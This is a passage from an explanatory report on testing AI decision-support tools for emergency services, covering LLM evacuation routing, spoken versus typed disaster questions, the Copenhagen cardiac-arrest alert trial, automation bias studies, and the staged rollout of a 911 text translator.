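GPT-5.4 did far better, although Gonella and colleagues tested it on only two maps because of the cost. With individual messages, about 3 percent of civilians on the easy map ran into a threat. With short messages on the hard map, 2.3 percent ran into a threat, 57.7 percent reached an exit, and the other 40 percent ran out of time.

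The researchers treat running out of time as an acceptable result because the civilian is unharmed, which is too generous for a spreading fire. When threats moved in the tests with Gemma and Qwen3-VL, many civilians who would have run out of time among stationary threats ran into one instead, partly because the model had been sending them back and forth between two points. The researchers didn't test GPT-5.4 with moving threats, so its low failure rate may not hold in those conditions.

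Real evacuations would be harder in other ways. The model always had a complete, current view from above, its messages arrived instantly, and the civilians couldn't report a blocked street or ask a question.

### Missing and conflicting inputs

Incomplete input is normal in an ambulance. The smart glasses developed by Jin and colleagues switch to a different model as each new kind of input arrives. In a test of about 50 cases, they ranked the right protocol first in 70 percent of cases with the symptoms alone, 72 percent with vital signs added and 76 percent with all three kinds of input. Recommendations based on symptoms alone were nearly as accurate as those based on all three, although the difference amounts to only three cases.

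Other systems depend much more on one input. Gonella and colleagues replaced the map picture with an accurate list of which points were connected. In tests with short individual messages and stationary threats, this raised the share of civilians who ran into a threat by 18 percentage points for Gemma and 33 for Qwen3-VL.

Giving the models both the picture and the list was often worse than giving them the picture alone. Qwen3-VL's failure rate rose by 31 points. Gemma's hardly changed, but the share of civilians it saved fell by 28 points because more of them ran out of time. Testers can't assume that an extra input is harmless, even when it is correct. A system with four inputs can receive them in 15 combinations, from each input alone to all four together, and a service should test every combination that is likely to occur.

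Inputs can also contradict each other. For example, a school's floor plan may still label a room as a storeroom after it has been turned into a laboratory. EMRD includes a similar test. The researchers took the final prompt from each run and swapped the name of the room the model had chosen with that of another room. They left the recorded objects, doorways and picture unchanged, then asked the model to choose again.

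The open models moved to the room that now had the old name in 33 percent of runs, and the closed models in 22 percent. Some of this was ordinary variation, since repeating the original prompt produced the same move in 9 percent of runs for open models and 5 percent for closed models. The effect was statistically significant for seven of the eleven models and absent only for Gemini 4 Argon.

Following the name isn't always a mistake, because a name is also evidence and nothing in the prompt showed which part was wrong. The safest response would be to report the contradiction and let a person resolve it. A service should therefore count how often a model reports such contradictions, as well as how often its choice changes.

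### Typed and spoken questions

A model that accepts both text and speech should give equally good advice either way. Gupta, Mansoor and Purohit tested this in August 2026 with three open models in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs across Text and Audio Modalities for Accessible Disaster Assistance*. They wrote questions in the voices of four kinds of people: a pregnant woman, a mother with a toddler, a person who is hard of hearing and an elderly person with dementia. Each person said they had received an alert, such as a flood warning, and asked how to stay safe. Each model answered typed and recorded versions of each question.

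| Model | Similarity in meaning | Overlap in facts and wording |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| SALMONN | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

Higher scores mean the two answers were more alike. Audio Flamingo 3 had the lowest scores, and some of its answers to spoken questions left out the important advice. When the person with dementia typed a question about a dust advisory, the model recommended staying indoors, closing the windows and wearing a mask if going out. When the person asked the same question aloud, it replied that the elderly individual should follow safety protocols and stay informed. It seems to have described the recording instead of answering the speaker.

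The scores are harder to interpret. A model can give two different answers to the same typed question, and Gupta and colleagues don't report comparing repeated typed answers, so some of the difference may not come from speech. Different wording would also lower the overlap score, even if both answers were equally good. On the other hand, the recordings were clean and all came from one speaker. Real callers have different accents and dialects and may be shouting over an alarm, so the gap could be wider in practice.

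A dispatch centre can run a better version of this test. It should have several people record each question, add background noise, and mark whether each answer contains the steps the caller needs. It should also repeat the typed questions to see how much the answers vary when the input stays the same.

### Old data and slow answers

A correct answer can be out of date by the time it arrives. During the burn in Georgia, the structure most at risk changed from the pallets on the right to those on the left within about 18 minutes. A model could have correctly identified the right-hand pallets from an early frame, but a crew acting on that answer after the change could have gone to the wrong place.

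Gonella and colleagues varied the age of information by sending broadcasts every turn or only every fifth turn. With moving threats and the list of connected points instead of the picture, broadcasting every fifth turn raised the failure rate by 0.2 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the model and the difficulty of the map. This isn't good evidence that old information is harmless, because 73 to 80 percent of civilians on the easy and medium maps ran into a threat even with broadcasts every turn, which left little room for results to get worse.

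A better test would give a model pictures of the same scene that are 10 seconds, one minute and five minutes old. Ordinary software can check timestamps and reject pictures that are too old, so the service doesn't have to rely on the model to detect them.

Measured response times are scarce, but Jin and colleagues report how long it takes to detect objects in one picture on different hardware.

| Hardware | Time per picture |
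|---|---|
| Smart glasses | 3.2 seconds |
| Phone | 0.7 seconds |
| Small computer in a backpack | 0.08 seconds |
| Large server | 0.03 seconds |

These times don't include sending the picture to another device, and the wireless link slows down as the technician walks away from the backpack. The glasses measure the link regularly and process the picture themselves when sending it would take longer. If the backpack computer fails, the glasses continue with stored results that are at most one step old. A step is the arrival of new data, so the results could be a few seconds or several minutes old.

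Losing the link to the backpack computer can also make the answers less accurate, because the larger speech recognisers didn't fit in the glasses' memory and the glasses would have to use a small one. On recordings of one speaker made through the glasses, the largest recogniser got 5.6 percent of words wrong and the smallest 31.5 percent. A test with a strong connection would show neither the slower response nor the extra errors.

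An average response time can hide long delays, which in an emergency cause harm of their own. Services should instead set a time limit that nearly all answers must meet, as the standards for answering 911 calls do. They should measure the time from when the camera takes the picture to when the answer appears on the responder's screen.

### A test matrix for one decision

Suppose a fire department is considering a model that identifies the house most at risk, to help a commander decide where to send the next engine. The model uses colour and thermal images from a drone and a spoken report from the crew, and it can abstain. The department wants it to identify the wrong house in fewer than 10 percent of scenes and to respond within 30 seconds.

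If the model names the wrong house in at most 2 of 61 separate scenes, the department can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 10 percent. A model with a true error rate of 2 percent would pass this test about 88 percent of the time.

| Condition | Test scenes | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 61 fires in the department's own district | At most 2 wrong houses, and an answer for at least 49 scenes |
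| Smoke | 61 fires with the visibility recorded | At most 2 wrong houses |
| Night | 61 fires after dark | At most 2 wrong houses |
| Unfamiliar places | 61 fires in other districts, some with fences, sheds or burned cars | At most 2 wrong houses |
| No thermal picture | Daylight scenes with the thermal picture blacked out | At most 2 wrong houses, and a warning every time |
| Conflicting report | Daylight scenes with a crew report that names a house far from the fire | At most 2 wrong houses without a warning |
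| Noisy speech | Daylight scenes with the report read by several people over engine noise | At most 2 wrong houses |
| Old picture | Daylight scenes with a picture taken five minutes earlier | The software rejects the picture every time |
| Weak connection | Daylight scenes with the link slowed, then cut | At most 2 scenes with a wrong or late answer, not counting those with a prompt notice that no answer is coming |

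The minimum of 49 answers in daylight prevents a model from passing by abstaining every time. The other conditions have no such minimum because abstaining may be the right response when the model can't see. The department should also score a simple rule, such as naming the house nearest the flames, on the same scenes.

The last five tests reuse the daylight scenes, so they take little extra work. The first four are harder because they need 244 separate fires in total. A department that films ten training burns a year would take about six years to complete one row. It could share recordings with other departments and use simulated smoke to find obvious faults early. Until a row has enough real fires, the commander should make decisions in that condition without the model.

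Suppose the model passes every test except the one at night, where it names the wrong house in 7 of 61 scenes. In smoke it names no wrong houses but abstains in 40 scenes. The department could try the model by day and switch it off after dark. The department could also leave it on in smoke, as long as commanders know it will usually give no answer.

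## Testing whether people decide better with the system

A model could pass every test in the fire department's matrix without improving the commander's decisions. The commander may already have picked the right house, may ignore a correct answer or may follow a wrong one. Researchers therefore have to compare the decisions people make with and without the system. The fullest such comparison in emergency work took place in Copenhagen. A speech model there recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, but showing dispatchers its alerts made no clear difference to how many they recognised.

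### The Copenhagen cardiac arrest trial

A dispatcher who recognises that a patient's heart has stopped can tell the caller how to give cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) until the ambulance arrives, but dispatchers often miss it. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) cites a review in which dispatchers recognised 79 percent of cardiac arrests, with results ranging from 46 to 98 percent. One common reason is that 30 to 60 percent of patients gasp or snore after their heart stops, and callers and dispatchers often mistake this for normal breathing.

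In *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019) trained a model to recognise cardiac arrest from the sound of a call and compared it with dispatchers on 108,607 recorded calls from 2014. The model found more of the arrests and took a median of 44 seconds to recognise one, compared with 54 for the dispatchers.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of the live trial, which ran from September 2018 to December 2019 in the dispatch centre that serves Copenhagen's 1.8 million people. Every second, the model estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest from the conversation so far. Whenever the estimate passed a fixed threshold, a computer randomly either showed an alert on the dispatcher's main screen or only recorded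 it. Dispatchers who saw an alert could ignore it, but if they didn't, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician on board immediately.

The model was as accurate on live calls as it had been on recordings.

| | Model, recorded calls | Dispatchers, recorded calls | Model, live calls | Dispatchers, live calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84.1% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 77.5% |
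| Specificity | 97.3% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 20.9% | 33.0% | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The live figures cover 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were cardiac arrests. The model did not process another quarter of the centre's calls because its servers could not handle the load.

The computer assigned 5,242 calls with an alert to one group or the other. The researchers excluded 4,283 calls in which the patient turned out not to have had a cardiac arrest, along with repeat calls, calls in which someone had already started CPR and a few other kinds. That left 654 confirmed arrests.

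| Outcome | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant (P = .15 for recognition). Dispatchers who could see the alert recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after it appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared for those who could not see it. The model was almost exactly as accurate on live calls as in the tests on recordings, but a buyer who relied on those tests would have expected the alerts to help dispatchers much more.

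### How much benefit the trial rules out

The result is weaker evidence against the alerts than it looks. Blomberg and colleagues planned the trial to detect a gain of 10 percentage points in recognition, roughly the gap between the model and dispatchers on the recordings. But dispatchers in the group without alerts already recognised 90.5 percent of arrests, so even perfect alerts could have added only 9.5 points.

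Dispatchers did so well in that group because of how the trial selected its calls. Their live sensitivity was 77.5 percent across all 1,110 arrests, but 90.5 percent across only those that the model had also detected. Arrests that are easy for the model to detect are probably easy for many dispatchers too. The difference between the model's sensitivity and the dispatchers' is therefore a poor forecast of how much the model will help them. A service should instead count the events that the model detects and its staff miss.

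The dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests with alerts and 304 of 336 without, a difference of 2.6 points. Its standard error is

√(0.931 × 0.069 ÷ 318 + 0.905 × 0.095 ÷ 336) = 0.021

so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 6.8 points. At the upper end, the alerts would have prevented about 70 percent of the missed arrests. At the lower end, they would have caused about 17 percent more. One table in the paper gives 93.7 percent instead of 93.1 percent for the group with alerts, which would shift the interval to between −0.9 and 7.3 points.

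If the true gain were 2.6 points, a trial would need about 3,500 arrests to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Collecting that many would take about seven years at the Copenhagen trial's rate.

The design may also have hidden some of the benefit. The same dispatchers handled calls in both groups, so what they learned from alerts may have helped them on calls without alerts. But the main comparison left out every false alert, so it can't show whether alerts led dispatchers to send more ambulances to patients who didn't need one. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but it doesn't prove that such alerts are useless.

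### The cost of obeying every alert

Dispatchers failed to recognise 22 arrests when the alert was on their screen and 32 when it was hidden. If they had acted on every alert, including the hidden ones, they would have recognised all 54. In the group that saw alerts, they would also have recognised the other arrests about 20 seconds sooner.

Blomberg and colleagues calculated how many more ambulances dispatchers would have sent if they had obeyed every alert. Dispatchers had already sent a full cardiac arrest response to about two thirds of the 4,283 calls with a false alert, because they too had judged the patient to be in serious danger. Obeying the alert on the other 1,519 would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens from 56,449 to 57,968, or 2.7 percent. Dispatchers would have sent about three extra ambulances a day and recognised one extra arrest every nine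 days.

These figures also help explain why dispatchers ignored some correct alerts. The model's positive predictive value was 17.8 percent overall, but an alert matters only when the dispatcher hasn't already decided to act. On those calls, only about 54 of 1,573 alerts (3.4 percent) were correct, so a dispatcher who doubted one was nearly always right. Acting on these alerts is still the better policy if a missed arrest is more than 28 times as bad as an unnecessary response, but nobody had told the dispatchers how to weigh one against the other.

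Blomberg and colleagues say that they should have trained the dispatchers more and that the model needs higher specificity. The number of alerts was probably not the main problem, because the computer showed only about five a day to the whole centre. That gave dispatchers little reason to tire of them, but also few chances to see one proved right.

The model was also weak in some situations where dispatchers needed help. Lee and colleagues describe a later error analysis, which found that the model often missed arrests when the caller reported normal breathing, described symptoms misleadingly or had trouble with the language. Callers' accounts of breathing and language barriers are also among the main reasons dispatchers miss arrests. Like the dispatcher, the model has only the call audio, so it has no visual evidence that a patient is gasping.

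### Later evidence from dispatch centres

No later trial has settled the question. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues searched the literature in June 2024 and found only one randomised trial of any method for improving the recognition of cardiac arrest in emergency calls, the Copenhagen trial. The review by Lee and colleagues, which ran to August 2026, added only the Swedish dispatch trial, which concerned low-priority patients. The review also covered another cardiac arrest model in live use, which had a sensitivity of 86 percent and recognised arrests after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 seconds for dispatchers. This comparison does not show whether dispatchers would have acted sooner on the model's alerts.

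Dispatchers in the Swedish trial changed their decisions when they could see the tool's choice. They sent the ambulance to the patient it ranked highest in 80.9 percent of cases, compared with 54.0 percent when they couldn't see it. The ambulance went to the sickest patient in 68.3 percent of cases when dispatchers could see the tool's choice and 62.5 percent when they couldn't. Spangler and colleagues estimate that this would have been 72.2 percent if dispatchers had always followed the tool and 55.7 percent if they had chosen at random. Dispatchers with the tool therefore did better than dispatchers without it, but probably worse than the tool would have done alone.

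The colour that marked the tool's confidence had almost no effect on whether dispatchers followed its choices. They followed 81.7 percent of its high-confidence choices and 80.3 percent of the others, although the high-confidence choices were right more often (78.5 against 67.4 percent). The colour could have been useful if dispatchers had used it to decide when to rely on their own judgement. A service can't assume that people will use a calibrated probability just because it is displayed.

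Several differences might explain why advice changed decisions in Sweden but hardly did in Copenhagen. The Swedish dispatchers pressed a button to ask for advice when they had to choose. The Copenhagen alert appeared in the middle of a conversation, often after the dispatcher had formed an opinion, and was usually false. Neither trial tested whether these differences affected the results.

The Swedish result is also fragile. Lee and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias. Some dispatchers may have repeated the comparison when the computer didn't show them the tool's choice, since 200 of the 350 comparisons the researchers had to discard came from the group that wasn't shown it. The P value was 0.047, and the researchers found that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing vital signs could change whether the result was significant.

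Dispatchers may also set a tool aside when they most need help. *Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026) found that ambulance dispatchers used an automatic vehicle-assignment system less as events became more complex. That could be a mistake, or the dispatchers could know that the system handles complex events badly. Finding out requires comparing the outcomes of complex events with and without the system, because usage rates don't show whether dispatchers were right to use it.

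### When people follow wrong advice

A good model can fail to help because people ignore its alerts, but also because of automation bias. This bias can lead people to accept wrong advice (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the system didn't report it (an error of omission). For example, a dispatcher might send an engine to a dust cloud because of an alert, or stop looking at the camera images because no alert has come. Most of the recent experiments study doctors' errors of commission, so they show how skilled people respond to advice but don't measure the size of the effect in a dispatch centre.

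*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on time pressure. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from an AI model. They worked against the clock on half of the images. The experts were more accurate overall with the AI, but in about 7 percent of cases they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger because the experts relied more on the AI.

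Researchers can measure reliance on a numerical estimate with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a commander thinks 10 people are inside a building, the model estimates 30 and the commander settles on 20. The commander has given the model's advice a weight of (20 − 10) ÷ (30 − 10) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the commander ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the commander adopted it completely. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, while general practitioners in one experiment gave an AI's estimates of cancer risk a weight of about 0.54. The weight should depend on how accurate the adviser is compared with the person receiving the advice.

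An important weakness of their experiment is that everybody worked alone first and with the AI second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Earlier research on time pressure is also mixed, with some studies finding that people rely on automation more when they are short of time and others finding that they rely on it less. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI in ambulance services, points to two things that a designer can control. People rely more on AI suggestions when they have had little time to look at the case beforehand, and they follow suggestions less blindly when they have enough time to decide afterwards, but many emergencies don't allow enough time for either.

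AI errors can still mislead doctors who have been trained to evaluate AI output critically. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan had completed a 20-hour course that included this training. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors named the correct diagnosis first in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for the doctors with error-free recommendations. About 70 percent of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

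That trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 health professionals that included an unaided baseline. Correct recommendations helped them greatly, but wrong ones made them less accurate than they were without AI. According to the same review, explanations don't reliably help and can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

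Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The least experienced rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82 percent correctly when it was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the figures don't show how often radiologists would make mistakes with a real product.

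Experiments like these can still inform a decision if the testers report results for right and wrong advice separately. Suppose correct advice raises the share of good decisions by g points and wrong advice lowers it by l points. If a share A of the advice is correct, then

net gain = A × g − (1 − A) × l

and the advice helps only if A is greater than l ÷ (g + l). Take responders who make the right decision 75 percent of the time unaided. If correct advice raises this to 85 percent and wrong advice lowers it to 45 percent, the advice has to be right more than 75 percent of the time to be worth having. With advice that is right 90 percent of the time, the responders would be right 81 percent of the time. They would do better than before, but worse than the model by itself.

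Experiments with doctors have found the same pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors access to a language model and others only their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 doctors, the median score was 76 percent for those with the model and 74 percent for those without it, and that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. This result doesn't justify removing the person from a service, because the model received a complete, well-written case, which somebody has to produce first.

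People are also poor judges of whether advice has helped them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* tested 185 medical students, of whom 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than did students whose accuracy hadn't changed. Asking dispatchers whether a tool is useful is therefore no substitute for measuring their decisions.

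### Members of the public using a chatbot

The gap between a model's answers and people's decisions can be much wider when the user has no training. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms in one of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to choose a response, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned them either to consult one of three language models or to use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

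When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right response in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2 percent. They chose the right response no more often than the group without a model, and named relevant conditions less often.

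The conversations show where the knowledge was lost. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 percent of conversations, so some 26 points were lost because people left out symptoms or a model misunderstood them. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that gave only part of the necessary information. At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the final answer. The models typically suggested two or three conditions, only a third of them correct, and people were not good at picking the right one. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

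Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these failures. On medical exam questions about the same conditions, the models sometimes scored above 80 percent where people using them scored below 20 percent. When AI models played the patients, they did better than real people. Their results in each scenario were only weakly related to how well real people chose a response, and unrelated to how well real people named conditions. A developer who tests an emergency chatbot only with simulated callers may therefore miss its worst problems.

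The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024, and current ones would probably ask better questions. But higher scores on complete scenarios wouldn't show that they do, since the three older models already did well on those. The participants were also calm and had as much time as they wanted, while a frightened caller may give an even less complete account.

### What an answer key cannot contain

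The Copenhagen registry of confirmed cardiac arrests was excellent for checking which alerts were correct, but the value of an alert also depended on facts that no registry or benchmark records.

| Missing from the key | Example | Study that can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| When the information arrived | The model recognises an arrest after the dispatcher has already done so | A simulation in which information arrives gradually, or timed records of live calls |
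| What the responder already knew | A crew has reported by radio that a house is empty | A crossover study that compares the same people's decisions with and without advice |
| Whether the advice changed the action | The dispatcher would have sent the ambulance anyway | Randomised alerts |
| Effects on other incidents | An ambulance sent to a false alarm reaches the next patient late | An exercise with several incidents, or a trial that randomises whole weeks |
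| What the other choice would have led to | Nobody knows if the fire would have reached the house that crews left undefended | Randomised alerts for the average effect, or a simulator for a single case |

Test designers can add some of this to an answer key, for example by timestamping each piece of information and giving credit only for answers that come early enough. They can't add the responder's reaction, because it doesn't exist until a responder uses the system. Shadow operation can't capture that reaction either, because staff never see the output.

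### Simulation exercises

In a simulation, trained actors can report the same emergency to a dispatch centre many times, and nobody gets hurt if the software fails. Because the testers know what each caller was told to reveal, and when, they can see whether a dispatcher asked the right question, which they couldn't tell from the final choice of vehicle.

*Impact of a Prototype Combining Recommender Functionality With Structured Documentation* (Fotland, 2026) reports a test of a decision-support prototype at five Norwegian medical call centres. The prototype suggested questions for the operator to ask and turned the answers into notes. Twenty-two nurses took calls about 15 invented cases, first with their usual tools and then, five months later, with the prototype. Raters who didn't know which period a call came from scored the recordings.

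The average score for medical quality rose from 6.83 to 7.16 out of 10, while the accuracy of the nurses' triage decisions didn't change significantly. The nurses became worse at finding out where the patient was and at making sure the caller understood the decision. Checking only the triage decisions against an answer key would not have revealed these declines, even though a mistake about the patient's location could send an ambulance to the wrong address.

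The study also shows how easily a simulation can make a system look better than it is. The developers had trained the prototype on the 15 cases used in the test, and the nurses had already handled those cases once. No comparison group repeated the cases with the old tools, so nobody can separate the effect of the prototype from the effects of practice. Testers can avoid both problems by using new cases and choosing at random who gets the system.

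No exercise fully reproduces the stress of a real emergency, and the effect of stress is hard to predict. *From 911 to Hospital* explains that stress can sharpen attention when people feel able to cope, but tends to harm memory and organisation when they don't. Testers can add some pressure with a second incident, a failing radio or a strict time limit. Exercises with several incidents also show whether a tool that improves one decision draws attention away from another, if testers score every incident, not just the one the tool was built for.

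*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that most randomised studies of AI help with diagnosis have used fixed written cases, which leave out the passage of time. In its own test, an AI listened to a simulated consultation and made suggestions while the doctor was still asking questions. This is closer to an emergency call, where a correct suggestion can interrupt a useful question.

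### Crossover studies

In a crossover study, each dispatcher makes some decisions with the system and others without it. Dispatchers differ greatly in skill, and comparing each one with themselves removes that difference from the result. A centre with only 20 dispatchers can therefore learn more from a crossover study than from splitting them into two groups of ten.

Half of the participants should start with the system and half without it. Otherwise, improvement from practice will look like a benefit of whichever condition comes last. Each person should also see different cases in the two periods, and the testers should swap the sets between people so that an easier set doesn't favor one condition. A gap between the periods helps people forget particular cases, but it can't undo what they have learned from the system about cases in general.

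The testers also have to decide how often the system will be wrong. If it errs on one case in 20, a session of 40 cases will contain about two errors, too few to show how people respond to them. If the testers insert many more, participants may notice and stop trusting the system. The testers can keep the errors at a realistic rate and use more participants, or they can insert extra errors, report the results for right and wrong advice separately, and combine them with the formula above. The second approach assumes people would respond to each error the same way if errors were rarer. That may well be optimistic, because people who seldom see a system fail have less reason to check it.

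Asking people for their own decision just before they see the advice shows directly whether the advice changed their minds. But this takes time, and people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to give it up. Rosbach and colleagues avoided this by collecting the unaided estimates weeks earlier. A fire service could do the same with recorded scenes, but not with a live fire.

### Randomised alerts

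Once a system runs on live calls, a computer can show dispatchers its output on a random half of them, as in Copenhagen. The two groups of calls then differ only by chance and by what the dispatcher saw, so comparing their outcomes measures the effect of the advice. This comparison is also the best available evidence of what would have happened otherwise, but it gives only an average. It can't show whether a particular patient would have lived if the dispatcher had seen the alert.

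Hiding alerts that might save someone is hardest to justify ethically when there is already good evidence that the alerts help. Before then, showing them to everyone could also do harm, and the service may never detect it. The Copenhagen dispatchers worked as before when the computer hid an alert, so callers in that group received the usual standard of care.

Staff who want to see the advice can undermine the method by repeating a request until they are assigned to see it. To prevent this, Spangler and colleagues programmed their server to give repeated requests about the same patients the same assignment, but dispatchers could still get a new one by adding another patient to the comparison. A safer design fixes each call's assignment when the call arrives, before anyone asks for advice.

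Randomising single calls also hides effects on other incidents. If alerts send three unnecessary ambulances a day across a city, patients in both groups wait longer for the remaining ambulances, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal the delay. To detect it, a service can randomly choose whole weeks to have the alerts on or off, then compare response times for all its calls, not only those with an alert.

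This need not require a much larger trial. Copenhagen had about nine eligible arrests a week. If the within-week correlation were 0.02, the design effect would be 1 + 8.4 × 0.02, so the trial would need about 17 percent more arrests. The greater difficulty is that dispatchers know which kind of week it is and may work differently as a result.

A small centre with 200 eligible cardiac arrests a year would need more than 17 years to collect the 3,500 required to detect a gain like the one in Copenhagen. It could instead join a trial with other centres, or measure something that happens more often, such as whether the advice changed which vehicle the dispatcher sent and how quickly. The Swedish trial took the second approach, since every choice between waiting patients gave a result. But a faster or different dispatch helps the patient only if the new choice is better, so the centre should have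 experts review a sample of the changed decisions without telling them which choice came from the tool.

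## Introducing a system in stages and watching it in use

A trial measures a system's effect over a fixed period, but a service may then use the system for years while its callers, staff and software change. Many services start using a system without a trial. It is safer to introduce a system in stages, to decide beforehand what result would stop it at each stage, and to keep checking it afterwards. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe a 911 centre that skipped most of these steps when it began translating text messages by machine.

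### A 911 translator for 55 languages

Court and colleagues don't name the city, but the details match Columbus, Ohio, which started using the software on 9 April 2025. WOSU's *Columbus rolls out 911 software that translates texts from 55 languages* (2025) reports that the software is part of a five-year, $1.5 million contract for all the city's 911 hardware and software. It detects the language of a text, shows the dispatcher an English translation and translates the reply. The city's *Columbus Introduces New 911 Capabilities* (2025) promised "accurate, actionable translations in 55 languages", and the supplier, Intrado (2025), said the new tools would help speed up emergency response.

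Court and Downing visited the centre in September 2025 with two colleagues from a refugee organisation, a native Arabic speaker and a native Nepali speaker. The supplier had given staff no evaluation data. Microsoft's cloud service does the translating, and staff said Microsoft gives them no access to the model or its training data. The supplier's representative said the system was meant to speed up responses for people with limited English, but nobody was measuring whether it did.

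Both testers had problems. The software was designed to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, a formal variety that people rarely use in text messages, and it handled dialect words and spellings poorly. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most Nepali speakers in the area belong to a Bhutanese-Nepali community that texts almost entirely in Latin letters. The Nepali tester wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard and couldn't find all the symbols he needed. Only AT&T's network delivered texts in non-Latin scripts, so a Nepali speaker with another carrier couldn't have used the service in either script.

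Neither the dispatcher nor the texter can easily notice a translation mistake. The dispatcher sees both the original text and the translation but usually can't read the original. The texter doesn't see the translation or which language the software detected, and nobody tells them that a machine is translating.

This is thin evidence about how often the translator fails, because it comes from one test session without error counts. Court and colleagues say that the service had handled too few texts for a statistical analysis. The city had done some testing, since WCMH's *Columbus launches multi lingual video enhanced 911 system* quotes a resident who had helped a group test the service. But two native speakers with a list of ordinary messages still found serious gaps in a single visit, five months after the launch.

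### Whether some access is better than none

Supporters of such a tool can argue that even a poor translation is better than a message nobody can read. The argument is strongest for people who can't speak, such as someone hiding from an attacker.

Court and colleagues reply that the proper comparison is with a qualified human interpreter, because US law already requires emergency services to provide access in other languages. The centre has interpreters for voice calls and used them for about 4,000 of its 670,000 calls in 2024. Its staff prefer voice calls because they can hear background noise and distress. Yet one local news outlet reported that residents could now text instead of using an interpreter. A resident who did so would be replacing a trained interpreter with software of unknown quality.

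The reply is right for anyone who can make a call. For someone who can't, the tool should be compared with a human translator, or with no translation if the centre can't reach a translator in time. Even then, a bad translation can be worse than none. A dispatcher who can't read a message knows to get help, but may not notice that a fluent translation is wrong. To know whether the tool helps these texters, the centre needs error rates for each language.

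### From purchase to routine use

*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026), a proposal for introducing AI in medicine, recommends that every move to a new stage have acceptance criteria set in advance, named people in charge and a way to go back. The table applies these recommendations to a translation service like the one in Columbus. The numbers are only examples.

| Stage | Entry condition | Data to record | Result that stops progress |
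|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The centre has listed the languages, dialects and scripts that residents use in texts | The supplier's error rates on emergency messages in each language, known failures and model version | The supplier has no results for a language, or they exceed the centre's limit |
| Shadow operation | The supplier's results meet the limit | Every translation, its delay and an interpreter's later verdict | Any serious error in 59 separate messages in a language |
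| Limited use with a person checking | The language passed in shadow operation, and staff have practised without the tool | Interpreters' corrections, time to dispatch and texts the software declined to translate | Dispatch is slower than with an interpreter alone, or a serious error gets past the check |
| Wider use | Errors stayed within the limit over an agreed number of conversations | Random checks, complaints, outages and software versions | An audit finds too many errors, or the supplier changes the model without notice |
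| Withdrawal | A stop result that the supplier hasn't fixed by an agreed date | The reason, the languages affected and what residents have been told | No return to use until a new version passes shadow operation |

Columbus could have demanded the evidence in the first row before signing. Court and colleagues want suppliers to provide a model card, a document that lists a model's intended uses, performance and known risks. For a translator, they want separate results for each language under emergency-like conditions. A supplier that can't provide these results may still have a good product, but the centre then has to pay for the missing tests.

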